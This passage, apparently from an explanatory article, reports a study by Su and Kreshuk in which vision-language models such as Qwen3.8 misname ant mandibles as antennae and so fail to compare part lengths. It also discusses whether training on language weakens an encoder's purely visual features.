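|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| Gemma4-31B | 93.0 | 80.1 | 54.6 | 50.4 |
| ChatGPT5.6-Terra | 86.2 | 83.4 | 69.8 | 79.7 |

Su and Kreshuk then highlighted one body part in green and asked the models to name it. Qwen3.8 recognised antennae 97.5% of the time but mandibles only 0.4%. Across the models, 99% of the wrong answers for mandibles were "antennae". Inside Qwen3.8's language model, the image tokens over the mandibles were also most similar to the word "antennae". The model may therefore have been measuring the wrong part, which could explain why the antennae comparison suffered too.

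When the researchers highlighted both ants' mandibles in green and asked only about the green regions, Qwen3.8's accuracy rose to 81.4%. The model could therefore compare the lengths when it didn't have to find the mandibles first.

Su and Kreshuk suggest that training a vision encoder together with a language model pulls image tokens towards words and weakens the purely visual similarities between patches. In Qwen3.8's encoder, links between similar patches looked less orderly in the last layer than in the first, but in DINOv3, which learned from images alone, they looked more orderly in the last layer.

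That comparison doesn't establish the cause, because the two encoders differ in more than their exposure to language. Being able to name a part also can't be strictly necessary for comparing it. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, Qwen3.8 compared mandibles correctly 56.0% of the time in a smaller sample, although it never named them correctly when they were highlighted. A better test would be to train copies of one vision encoder with and without a language model, and check whether only the copies trained with one get worse at comparing unnamed parts.
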